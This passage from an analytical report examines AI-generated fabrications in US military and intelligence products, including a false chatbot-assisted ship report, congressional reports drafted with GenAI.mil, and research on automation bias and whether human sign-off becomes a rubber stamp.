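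The answer to the last question would show whether this failure was unusual. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but the accounts give no number and do not explain how anyone found them. A command could answer much of this if it kept a list of false AI-assisted reports and recorded the stage at which it caught each one.

Earlier checks would be valuable even if the final one is very good. If the final check catches nine out of ten false reports, ten out of every hundred that reach it would get through. If an earlier reviewer had removed eighty of those hundred, twenty would reach the final check and two would get through. This assumes that the two checks are independent. If both reviewers rely on the same chatbot summary, the second adds much less protection.

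On present evidence, the last review caught the false claim after any earlier checks had missed it. The system did not simply work as intended, because a report this serious should not get as far as a boarding party before someone discovers that its main claim is false. The late check may have been routine, so the evidence does not show that luck prevented the boarding.

### Would a common standard have helped?

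CNN reported that the military and the intelligence community have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. The Maritime Executive reported that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

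This matches the differences among the published texts, although the intelligence community does have common sourcing standards that cover AI tools. CNN's point is that there is no shared procedure for testing whether an AI tool's output is true.

A useful common rule would require the analyst to name the original record behind any claim that could lead to the use of force, and a second person to open that record before release. For this report, the second person would have looked for the cargo on the manifest. A rule that only repeated "distrust and verify" would not have helped much, because the analyst was already expected to check the answer under existing guidance.

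The best argument for a common standard is that it would help officers who receive reports from other commands. An officer in the Middle East cannot easily know what checks a command in Hawaii requires. If every command had the same minimum, the officer could at least know which checks a released report had been through. Without one, checking everything again is safest but slow, and officers may be tempted to trust a report because of its format.

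A stricter standard would take more time, and the military has good reasons to value speed. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that AI-enabled intelligence lets special operators carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026)). Bradley pointed to the rescue that April of an F-15 pilot shot down behind enemy lines, which depended on several organizations sharing information that was updated as quickly as events changed. Having to reopen every source during such a rescue could delay it long enough for the pilot to be killed.

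Bradley also stressed that commanders must be able to trust their data, but he focused on adversaries who might use AI agents to break in and alter it. No such attack was reported in the ship case. Protecting a database would not stop an analyst's own chatbot from drawing a false conclusion from genuine records.

Checks can be proportionate to the decision. An analyst tracking hundreds of ships can reasonably let software sort them and accept some mistakes, because most of the results lead only to a closer look. When the plan is to board one of those ships, there is usually only one manifest to read, and an error has far more serious consequences.

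Hegseth's January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* is meant to create an "AI-first" military and turn intelligence into military capabilities faster, Schuler reports. Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the strategy also aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". That would bring tools like the one in this case to many more people who handle secret intelligence. The department's principles still require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment. They are compatible with the strategy but don't specify what an analyst should open before sending a report.

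### The senators' letter

Shortly after CNN's story, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ask for an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported the request on September 22. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Reed on the Armed Services Committee and Coons on the subcommittee that funds defense.

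The senators wanted the two officials to give inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, unrestricted access to examine the ship report and a US strike in Minab, Iran. Public reports on the Minab strike described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder reports that in what appears to be the same strike, the military missed a note identifying a target as a school. Old data can cause a deadly mistake even if a model invents nothing, so the two cases call for somewhat different remedies. A reviewer of the Minab target needed a current map or record, while a reviewer of the ship report needed to compare the chatbot's claim with the intelligence behind it.

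The senators described only a "potential AI-hallucination" and relied on public reporting for both cases. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. They also asked investigators to look for other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that the government had not disclosed.

They were less cautious in criticizing policy, accusing the administration of favoring adoption and "experimentation" over effective governance. They also objected to the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, but that could not have caused the ship report, because President Trump replaced the Biden-era directive on June 5 and CNN dates the episode to the spring. The January strategy is a more plausible influence, but nothing in the public account connects it to the analyst's choices.

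The senators also criticized the department for pressuring an AI company that had resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. They did not name the company, but in February Senator Mark Warner's office had made a similar complaint about the department's treatment of Anthropic in *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026). That dispute concerns what the military may do with a model and has little bearing on whether an analyst checked a manifest.

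The senators argued that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review can guarantee that, especially when analysts work from incomplete intelligence. A rule can require a named person to compare each important claim with its source before release. An inspector general could then check whether the person did so, which is a fairer test than whether the report had no errors.

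### What investigators could establish

An inspector general with full access could answer many of the questions that CNN's sources left open. The chat log, if it survives, would show what the analyst asked and whether the chatbot's answers included any caveats. Distribution records would show who released the report and who received it. The officials who stopped the operation could explain why they looked again. Interviews would matter most for the earlier stages, because a log seldom shows whether someone opened a source outside the AI system.

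Two disputes over inspectors general in 2025 explain why the senators emphasized access and did not take an unrestricted investigation for granted. In June, Warner, Coons and two House Democrats objected that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had interfered with the independence of the intelligence community's inspector general, according to *Senior Congressional Intelligence & Defense Leaders Press DNI Gabbard Over Illegal Interference* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2025). In November, House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked Hegseth for documents about the overhaul of the Pentagon inspector general's office. Both letters come from the administration's political opponents.

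Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions about the episode, according to Schuler. Central Command did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP. IANS's report on the senators' letter includes no reply from Hegseth or Clayton. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether an inspector general had opened an investigation or whether any command had changed its rules because of the episode. The senators also asked for greater public disclosure of any findings, which could otherwise remain entirely classified.

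## Reports to Congress drafted with GenAI.mil

Congress also oversees the military through hundreds of legally required reports that the Department of Defense writes about itself. In spring 2026, two senior officials praised the use of GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal, to draft such reports. Neither named a report drafted this way or described how anyone had checked one. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a fabrication in such a report. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because outsiders do not know which reports to examine.

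### What the officials said

In Washington on June 12, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, listed office uses of AI, including writing job descriptions and yearly reports to Congress. Speaking as a staff member might, he said, "load all the papers onto it and have it draft me a congressional report". He said the report would take five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026) contains the transcript.

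These numbers appear to be illustrative, not measured. It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking and approval. If they do, little time remains for opening sources. If they cover only the draft, comparing them with the 200 hours of "staffing time" is unfair, because those hours probably include checking.

The host, Dan Patt, asked about hallucinations and about how engaged staff are when they outsource work to a model. Michael replied that there are "risks in everything". He said 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training with Google, which is about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users he claimed. He also said the department had clear written policies, which he compared to the rules for web browsers. Browser rules limit what staff may look up but do not help anyone find a false sentence in a report. Michael did not mention human review of the reports.

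Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) said it was unclear how the department reviews these reports for accuracy. Rogelberg wrote in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) that the quality of the work was still unproven and that the department had not responded to Fortune's request for comment. According to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, staff must review content before they submit it. That requirement matches the department's general guidance but does not describe a procedure for reports to Congress.

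TechRadar also wrongly attributes the quotation in its headline to Michael. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) shows that the speaker was Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, at a conference on April 23. Because the quotation is genuine, a reviewer who only confirmed that someone had said it would miss the error.

Glassman described a team that owed Congress a report but was short of people. He did not want to tell Congress there would be no report, so he told the team to use GenAI.mil. About a week later, the team told him the result was the best report it had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not explain what made the report better. Its praise does not establish that the report's figures were correct.

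### Why a false figure would be hard to find

The number of required reports rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures cited by Ars Technica. Elizabeth Field, a former senior official at the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said staff read new defense laws "almost line by line" to find the requirements. Finding them and assigning each to an office can take three to six months, and some reports are due within a year.

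An office may therefore have only six to nine months for research, drafting and approval. AI drafting can reduce only part of the delay. The 195 hours saved in Michael's example equal about five weeks of one person's work, less than the time that passes before the office receives the assignment.

Some offices probably see the reports as a burden. Although the Hudson transcript contains no such remark, TechRadar attributes to Michael the view that only a handful of people read them. A drafter who believed this would have little reason to check a footnote. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, writes in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that before chatbots, leaders completed unwelcome paperwork by copying achievements from one soldier's award into another's. A 2015 study found that many leaders also invented dates for counseling sessions they had not held.

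Suppose a law requires a yearly report on delays in delivering spare parts. An office uploads last year's report and papers from ten depots, but one depot has sent no figure. The model might leave a gap, repeat last year's number or make up a plausible new one. If it makes one up, a congressional staff member will see ten figures. The staff member can check for sudden changes from last year, but a plausible number won't show one, and Congress has no access to the depot's database. GAO could ask for the underlying records, but would first need a reason to pick that report out of more than a thousand. Meanwhile, a committee might use the made-up figure to decide how much money the depot needs.

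The error could be harder to catch the following year, when the office would upload this year's report along with the new papers. The invented figure would then appear in an official source, so a reviewer who checked the new draft against the uploaded papers would confirm it. The reviewer would have to check the depot's own records to find the error.

Outsiders have caught similar mistakes when they could check the claims. Ars Technica cites a report on AI in business that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew after the research group GPTZero found false claims in its case studies. Nobody outside the department can check a depot's delivery times in this way.

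The department's AI rules do not reflect this difference. The public affairs instruction, with its review plan and notice to readers, does not cover reports to Congress, so people drafting those reports have only the general guidance to verify what the model writes. A press release about a bridge-building exercise is therefore subject to stricter AI rules than a report that may affect a budget. Budget staff and lawyers may still catch errors when a report passes through their offices, as they could before drafters used chatbots.

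Congress could fix much of this without new AI legislation. Each law that requires a report could also require the reporting office to keep a list of the original source record for every figure and to show that list to committee staff on request.

### The pressure to use the portal

In December 2025, Hegseth instructed staff to make GenAI.mil part of their daily work, and posters in the Pentagon "highly encouraged" them to use it. Glassman said approvingly that staff are "pressurized to use it". CDAO, the department's AI office, set up a task force to speed adoption (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

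Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy added deadlines for AI development and changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Models without such policies can still make up facts, such as a delivery time. The strategy also made model objectivity a main criterion for buying AI.

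Use of the tools has grown quickly, although the published figures count different things.

| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Staff using AI, according to Michael |
| April 2026 | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" of GenAI.mil, according to Glassman |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Staff using AI "every day", according to Michael |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil, according to Kelley |
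| September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users of GenAI.mil in one week, according to Graham |

Rogelberg calculated that the June figure was about 43 percent of a workforce of 3.5 million. By September, more than half used the portal in a single week. Michael's "every day" is probably an exaggeration. CDAO reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the portal's first six months. Even 90 million would be fewer than 60 per user, so many people must have used it only occasionally, although some had joined only recently.

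The growth does not show that staff skip their checks, but the incentives favor speed. Congress will notice a missing report, while a false figure in a report delivered on time may never be discovered. The general guidance also does not require a record of checks, so drafters get no visible credit for doing them.

### Where the saved time goes

Michael argued that AI takes over "drudgery" and leaves people more time for consequential work. Glassman mentioned training and other important tasks. Neither official said that staff spend the saved time checking reports, but their argument also applies to checking. If a draft takes five hours, an office could spend a full week on verification and still finish far ahead of the old schedule. An early draft could also help staff identify which claims need a source while there is still time to find one. Staff who write by hand until the deadline often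 have to check in a hurry.

Staff cuts make this less likely. The department eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about 10 percent of its civilian workforce, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce*. Glassman acknowledged that the department had lost "some really, really good people". In his example, GenAI.mil made up for missing staff rather than giving a full team more time. Some of those who left may have been the people who would have recognized a wrong number. Burke, who uses ChatGPT heavily, writes that users need to know the subject well to catch fabrications.

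Annual reports would be a good way to find out, because their subject and format change little. The department could compare the last edition that staff wrote without AI with the first that they drafted on GenAI.mil, using:

- the hours that staff spent on gathering material, drafting, checking and approval
- the number of factual corrections between the model's draft and the signed report
- the share of false claims in a random sample that an independent team traces to the original records
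- any corrections that the department later sent to Congress

If drafting hours fell while checking hours held steady or rose, staff would be using at least some of the saved time as predicted. If both fell, they would be spending the time on other things. The sample matters most because an office can spend many hours checking and still do it badly. The number of corrections is harder to interpret because a low number could mean either a good draft or a careless reviewer.

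Glassman did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring how much time people saved when they moved from typewriters to Microsoft Word. The comparison is fair for typing speed but leaves out accuracy, which nobody had to measure for a word processor because it did not supply the facts in a report. Hegseth's strategy also directs the department to use metrics for the effect of new AI capabilities on its missions. Those metrics could include the accuracy of what the department tells Congress.

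### The office for responsible AI

GAO's October 14 report examined how the department oversees the responsible use of AI. It found that, as of February 2026, the office in charge had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). GAO recommended that CDAO address the office's workforce needs.

The staffing gap matters less for individual reports than it may seem, because the office does not review them. GAO describes three parts of CDAO with significant roles:

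- The Responsible AI Division builds trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and also works to remove policy barriers to its adoption.
- The Policy Branch compares uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and risks.
- The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons and share them across the department.

The armed services and defense agencies carry out most of the practical work. None of the duties GAO lists includes reading a document before it goes to Congress. Even if the office had ten people who did nothing else, each would have about 140 reports to read per year.

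The vacancies could still affect the reports indirectly. A fully staffed office could test how often the models on GenAI.mil misreport an uploaded document or fill in a missing figure, and then warn drafters. Three people covering the whole department are less likely to have time to do this.

GAO also found problems with the Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department are supposed to coordinate. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have eased problems they had during that time. The council still has no charter, and GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule. The department agreed with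 both recommendations.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents in four cases said no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Some offices were therefore unsure about monitoring a system as a whole, which is a more basic step than checking each document. Ten selected cases cannot establish how common these answers would be across the 378 uses the department had reported by February.

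Michael now leads both the push for AI adoption and the office that oversees responsible use. In August 2025, the deputy secretary of defense moved CDAO into Michael's directorate to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). CDAO describes its approach as taking "calculated risks" for speed.

This creates a conflict when careful checking would slow adoption. The department has long argued that checking and adoption support each other, because people adopt tools they trust. Michael also defended the move at the Hudson Institute, saying that the defense secretary has 55 direct reports, while he himself can give real time to six organizations and help them get larger budgets. If he is right, the office should find it easier to fill its seven vacancies.

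## Whether approval becomes a rubber stamp

Sign-off on AI-assisted products probably tends to become a formality when the product is long, cites many sources and is due soon. The case for this is weaker when the product is short and its sources are at hand. There are no public figures on how often defense or intelligence reviewers catch fabrications, so the evidence consists of the rules, a few incidents, simple arithmetic and experiments on other tasks.

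Rubber-stamping means regularly approving products without doing the checking that approval implies. It doesn't require laziness or bad faith. A supervisor who reads every draft carefully for logic and tone but never opens a source is rubber-stamping the citations.

Effective review requires time, knowledge, access to sources and the authority to refuse. Supervisors and releasing officials usually have the authority, but whether they have the other three depends on the product.

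| Product | Condition most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memorandum | Time | Service rules tell users to verify everything but set no time aside for it |
| Press release | None in particular | The commander and the exercise roster are usually within reach |
| Intelligence assessment | Access | A reviewer may not have permission to see the original reporting |
| Urgent intelligence report | Time | Officials may act before the analyst has added the sources |
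| Report to Congress | Knowledge | People who would have recognized a wrong figure may have left in the 2025 staff cuts |

### Four premises

The argument that approval becomes a formality begins with the number of drafts, which grows faster than the time reviewers have to check them. Most drafts look sound, so a reviewer who skips a check usually faces no consequences. Superiors notice when a review is late, but not whether the reviewer checked the draft. Each signer also assumes that an earlier one looked at the sources.

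Use of GenAI.mil has grown while the civilian workforce has shrunk. A supervisor with six hours a week for review can spend 90 minutes on each of four drafts. If the software lets the team write twelve, each draft gets 30 minutes. But more users may not mean more products, and many chats never lead to anything that needs a signature. Congress also fixes the number of reports it requires, so faster drafting could leave more time for each of those. The argument that AI will increase the number of drafts is most convincing for memorandums and assessments that offices write on their own initiative.

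The closest recent evidence for the second premise is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modeled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work.

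| Error in the figure | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A value that broke the counting rules, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company | 31% |

Participants had the table and the rules on screen every time. They usually caught errors that only required comparing two numbers, but usually missed those that required understanding the subject. Citing a real regulation that covers the wrong kind of stock, as the spare-parts memorandum does, is an error that requires such understanding to catch. An invented article should be easier to catch because a search for it finds nothing, but the experiment did not include any nonexistent sources.

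Participants who had said a week earlier that they were skeptical of AI and automation were more accurate than enthusiasts. This gives some support to the "distrust" in "distrust and verify", although ordering reviewers to distrust AI may not make them skeptical.

The third premise fits the official texts, which don't require any record of checks. Pressure to use GenAI.mil every day adds to the incentive to work quickly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, treats organizations as a source of over-reliance on machines, along with individual users and technical design.

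An objection also creates work for the person who makes it. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the correct value whenever they flagged an error. These participants flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A reviewer who must replace every bad citation, or argue with its author, has a similar reason to let a doubtful one pass. Offices could reduce this work by allowing reviewers to return a draft with only the note "source not found".

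A fabrication that gets out can embarrass an office far more than a late paper, as the ship report showed. But this penalty is uncertain and may come months later, while the deadline may be only days away. Direct rewards for accuracy may not help much either. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a 75 pence bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The offer made no difference, though the sum may have been too small.

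The last premise concerns the value of a second signer. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students did a simple flight simulation, some alone and some in pairs. An automated aid signaled when to respond to their gauges and map, and six of its instructions were wrong. The researchers had told everyone that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Participants still followed an average of 3.25 of the six, and pairs did no better than individuals.

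Skitka also tested two remedies that resemble current defense guidance. One group was told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. Neither remedy reduced errors. Participants trained about how people over-rely on automation followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. They were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce.

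A supervisor who receives a finished draft the next day works under different conditions from two students at one screen, the second of whom also had multiplication problems to solve. A later reviewer could be more independent than a co-pilot, or rely even more on the first person's work. The ship case includes both possibilities, since the report circulated with its false claim intact and officials caught the error shortly before the boarding.

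### Sixty claims in twenty minutes

In an illustrative case, a report contains 60 checkable claims, 3 of which are fabricated. The reviewer has 20 minutes and needs 3 minutes per claim, so they can check 6, which they choose at random.

The first fabrication escapes if it is one of the 54 unchecked claims out of 60. If it does, 53 unchecked places remain out of 59 for the second, and then 52 out of 58 for the third. The chance that the reviewer misses all three is therefore:

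(54 × 53 × 52) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.725, or about 72%

A second reviewer who independently checks six random claims lowers this chance to 0.725 × 0.725, or about 53%. It stays at 72% if the second reviewer trusts the first signature, although the file now contains two names. With a list of the claims the first reviewer checked, the second could check six others and lower the chance slightly further, to 51%.

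A single reviewer can do better by checking the riskiest claims first. Suppose the reviewer marks 15 claims as risky because they contain exact figures, quotations or unfamiliar sources, or because the report's conclusion depends on them, and then checks six of the 15.

| Who checks what | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, six random claims | 72% |
| Two reviewers, the second trusting the first | 72% |
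| Two reviewers, six random claims each | 53% |
| One reviewer, six of the 15 riskiest, with all three fabrications among the 15 | 18% |
| The same, with two fabrications among the 15 | 34% |
| The same, with no fabrications among the 15 | 100% |

Good judgment about which claims are risky can help more than a second signature. But it can also fail completely, because a model may invent a dull detail, such as one depot's delivery time, that no reviewer would think to mark as risky. A compromise is to check four risky claims and two random ones from the rest. The chance of missing all three fabrications is then 36% if they are all among the risky claims and 87% if none are.

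Three minutes per claim is optimistic because it assumes that the sources are easy to open. If each took ten minutes to find and read, the reviewer could check only two claims and would have a 90% chance of missing all three fabrications. Even at three minutes each, the reviewer would have to check 32 claims to get that chance below 10%, which would take 96 minutes.

If a draft has 60 claims and three are fabricated, six random checks would find all three only about once in 1,700 reports. A reviewer who finds one should therefore return the whole draft for a full check, which takes three hours. If the reviewer just deletes the bad sentence, they will sign a report that still contains two fabrications, and they can truthfully say they checked it.

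### Evidence from other automated systems

The experiments by Skitka predate chatbots, and most research on human oversight concerns software that scores or classifies things. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined the policies themselves. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world and sorted them by what they expect of people:

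- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, or give extra rights to the people affected.
- Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion and can overrule the software.
- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably meet any of them. An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone click a button. People given discretion over an algorithm's output often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrule software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but their changes typically make the decisions worse. None of the policies that require meaningful involvement defines the term.

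Green's second criticism is that the policies make flawed software seem safe to adopt and shift blame toward front-line staff. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater".

The intelligence community's AI directive, ICD 505, mostly resembles Green's second group, since staff must be able to reject what the software produces. But part of Green's argument does not apply to document review. A judge has to weigh one prediction against another because no one can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Checking a citation is often tedious, but reviewers can usually do it, so failures of document review have more to do with time and habit than with human ability. Green also cites a success in a Pennsylvania county, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's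 errors.

The criticism about false security applies much better here. A commander may approve wider use of a chatbot because a person signs every product, without knowing whether the signers catch errors. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review, before it adopts the software. The Department of Defense could at least gather such evidence by testing its reviewers with drafts that contain known fabrications.

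How much people know about AI affects how they take its advice, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had a few seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

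People changed their answers in 23% of cases. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

These figures measure how often people followed advice, including good advice, so a high rate does not necessarily mean many errors. They suggest that a short course could lead some staff to trust AI more, by moving them from little knowledge to a moderate amount. That is a guess, because the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone. Practice on the task itself looks safer, and for a reviewer that includes learning the subject matter, such as spare parts or foreign ports.

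The best evidence against the rubber-stamp argument comes from the military. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all trials with the easier aircraft, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

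In about 45% of the same trials, in both groups, the AI was right and participants did not switch to its answer. The researchers count this as rejecting good advice, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. This suggests that future officers are unlikely to accept whatever a machine tells them. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the tests were relevant. Approval for a Pentagon network could have the same effect on GenAI.mil users, but clearing a model to handle sensitive data does not test whether it invents sources.

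Answers in the aircraft task are also much easier to verify than a report. The cadets had three features to compare, a clear right answer and a picture in front of them. They had formed their own view before seeing the advice, whereas a supervisor who opens an AI-written draft begins with the model's version. Green mentions experiments in which people worked better with algorithms when they first had to make a preliminary decision. A reviewer could similarly write down the expected stock figure, or look it up, before reading the draft.

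### What sign-off still accomplishes

Having to sign off may itself change how reviewers behave. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) ran simulated flights with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

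In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that these participants were less likely both to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions and to miss events the aid did not announce. Wilkins also notes that such experiments were short and had a researcher present as an authority figure, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts or whether it persists when no authority figure is present.

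Wilkins then tested 40 people in a computer game without an authority figure present. The half who expected an interview about their decisions afterward played differently from the rest, though Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience. Defense staff know in advance that they will have to sign, but they also know their audience and often its deadline.

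A supervisor who discovers an invented article usually hands the draft back, and the drafter removes the claim. The public hears only about fabrications that got past everybody or came close, as the ship report did. Public cases therefore make review look worse than it is, but it is impossible to say by how much without records of the errors that reviewers caught.

Even weak checks can make a careless drafter more careful. In the example above, a reviewer who checks six claims at random has a 28% chance of finding at least one of the three fabrications. A drafter who submits ten such reports has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. If that leads to an awkward conversation, the drafter may start opening sources, which protects later reports. This may be the best reason to keep sign-off even where reviewers have little time. Sign-off has this effect only if reviewers check a few claims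 each time and remember who wrote them.

Choosing a model that seldom guesses, or giving the model the source documents, should also prevent many fabrications and leave reviewers with fewer errors to find.

### Rare errors and declining attention

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert as fabrications become rarer. Suppose a better model leaves a single fabrication in one report out of twenty, instead of three in every report. A reviewer who still checks 6 claims out of 60 has a one-in-ten chance of finding the fabrication in that report, and so will find one in every 200 reports on average. At one report per working day, that means about nine months between discoveries, and most people would begin to wonder whether the checks are worth doing.

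Over 1,000 reports, the older model would produce 3,000 fabrications, and reviewers would find about 300 of them. The better model would produce 50, of which diligent reviewers would find about 5 and bored reviewers would find none. The better model is preferable even without review, but the signature would barely improve accuracy, while readers would still take it as a sign that someone had checked. Spot checks would also deter less, because a drafter could go years without getting caught.

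Skitka measured something close to this loss of attention in another experiment, with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced 94 of 100 events and missed the other six. These students knew the aid was imperfect and could see the same gauges as the others, but they overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. A good chatbot could also improve overall results while making its own failures harder to notice.

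Greater accuracy may make rubber-stamping worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and found that this made no difference to how well participants judged the next seven. But the task took around nine minutes, which is too short to show how months of error-free drafts would affect a supervisor.

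Sign-off can still be worthwhile when errors are rare, but their rarity weakens the claim that accountability will keep people checking, because a typical reviewer learns that skipping a check rarely has consequences. An office with a good model would probably get more from thoroughly checking an occasional report than from glancing at every one, as long as it also fully checks any claim that could lead to the use of force. For every twenty reports, checking one thoroughly takes three hours, while making six quick checks on each takes six hours in total.

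### Signs of nominal review

Agencies could look for signs of rubber-stamping in records they already have or could easily start keeping. None is conclusive, and most are more useful for raising suspicion about a review than for proving it was sound.

Approval time is the easiest warning sign to measure. Nobody can verify 60 claims in four minutes, so a signer who approves a document that quickly has relied on someone else's check or on no check at all. Twenty approvals in ten minutes late on a Friday would be another warning. A long approval time proves much less, because the signer may have left the document open while doing something else. Time was also a poor guide to accuracy in the emissions experiment. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues controlled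 for differences such as age and attitude to AI, slower participants were somewhat more accurate.

Rejection rates are harder to interpret. Green notes that British and European regulators have warned that a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the software too often. An office that has not returned a draft in a year deserves a closer look, but two offices could each return 2% of their drafts and review them very differently. In one, 2% of drafts contain a fabrication and reviewers catch them all. In the other, 20% do, and reviewers catch one in ten. Reviewers may also reject drafts for their style, or reject claims that are true, and a target for rejections would encourage both. The rate is useful only if an office records the reason for each rejection and has someone independently check a sample of the drafts that passed.

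A log of the sources a reviewer opened is better evidence of whether they checked the text. If the log is empty, the reviewer probably did not check, though an expert might know the audit well or have a paper copy on the desk. A full log shows that the reviewer opened the sources, but not that they understood them. Staff who know their clicks are counted can open sixty links without reading any of them. In the emissions experiment, the source was already on the screen, and participants still accepted about 23% of figures that came from the wrong year or category.

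Reviewers' comments are another clue to how closely they read. If a supervisor comments only on punctuation and tone for several months, the supervisor is probably checking little else. However, some reviewers settle factual questions by phone and leave no written record.

An office could test its reviewers most directly by planting known fabrications in some drafts and counting how many they catch. Unlike ordinary work, this also gives reviewers something to find often enough to keep them alert. It would not show how they perform on other kinds of errors, and they may check more carefully once they know about the test. Somebody outside the approval chain also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before release, because any that the reviewers miss would otherwise go out in the signed product.

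## Who is responsible when an approved product contains fabrications

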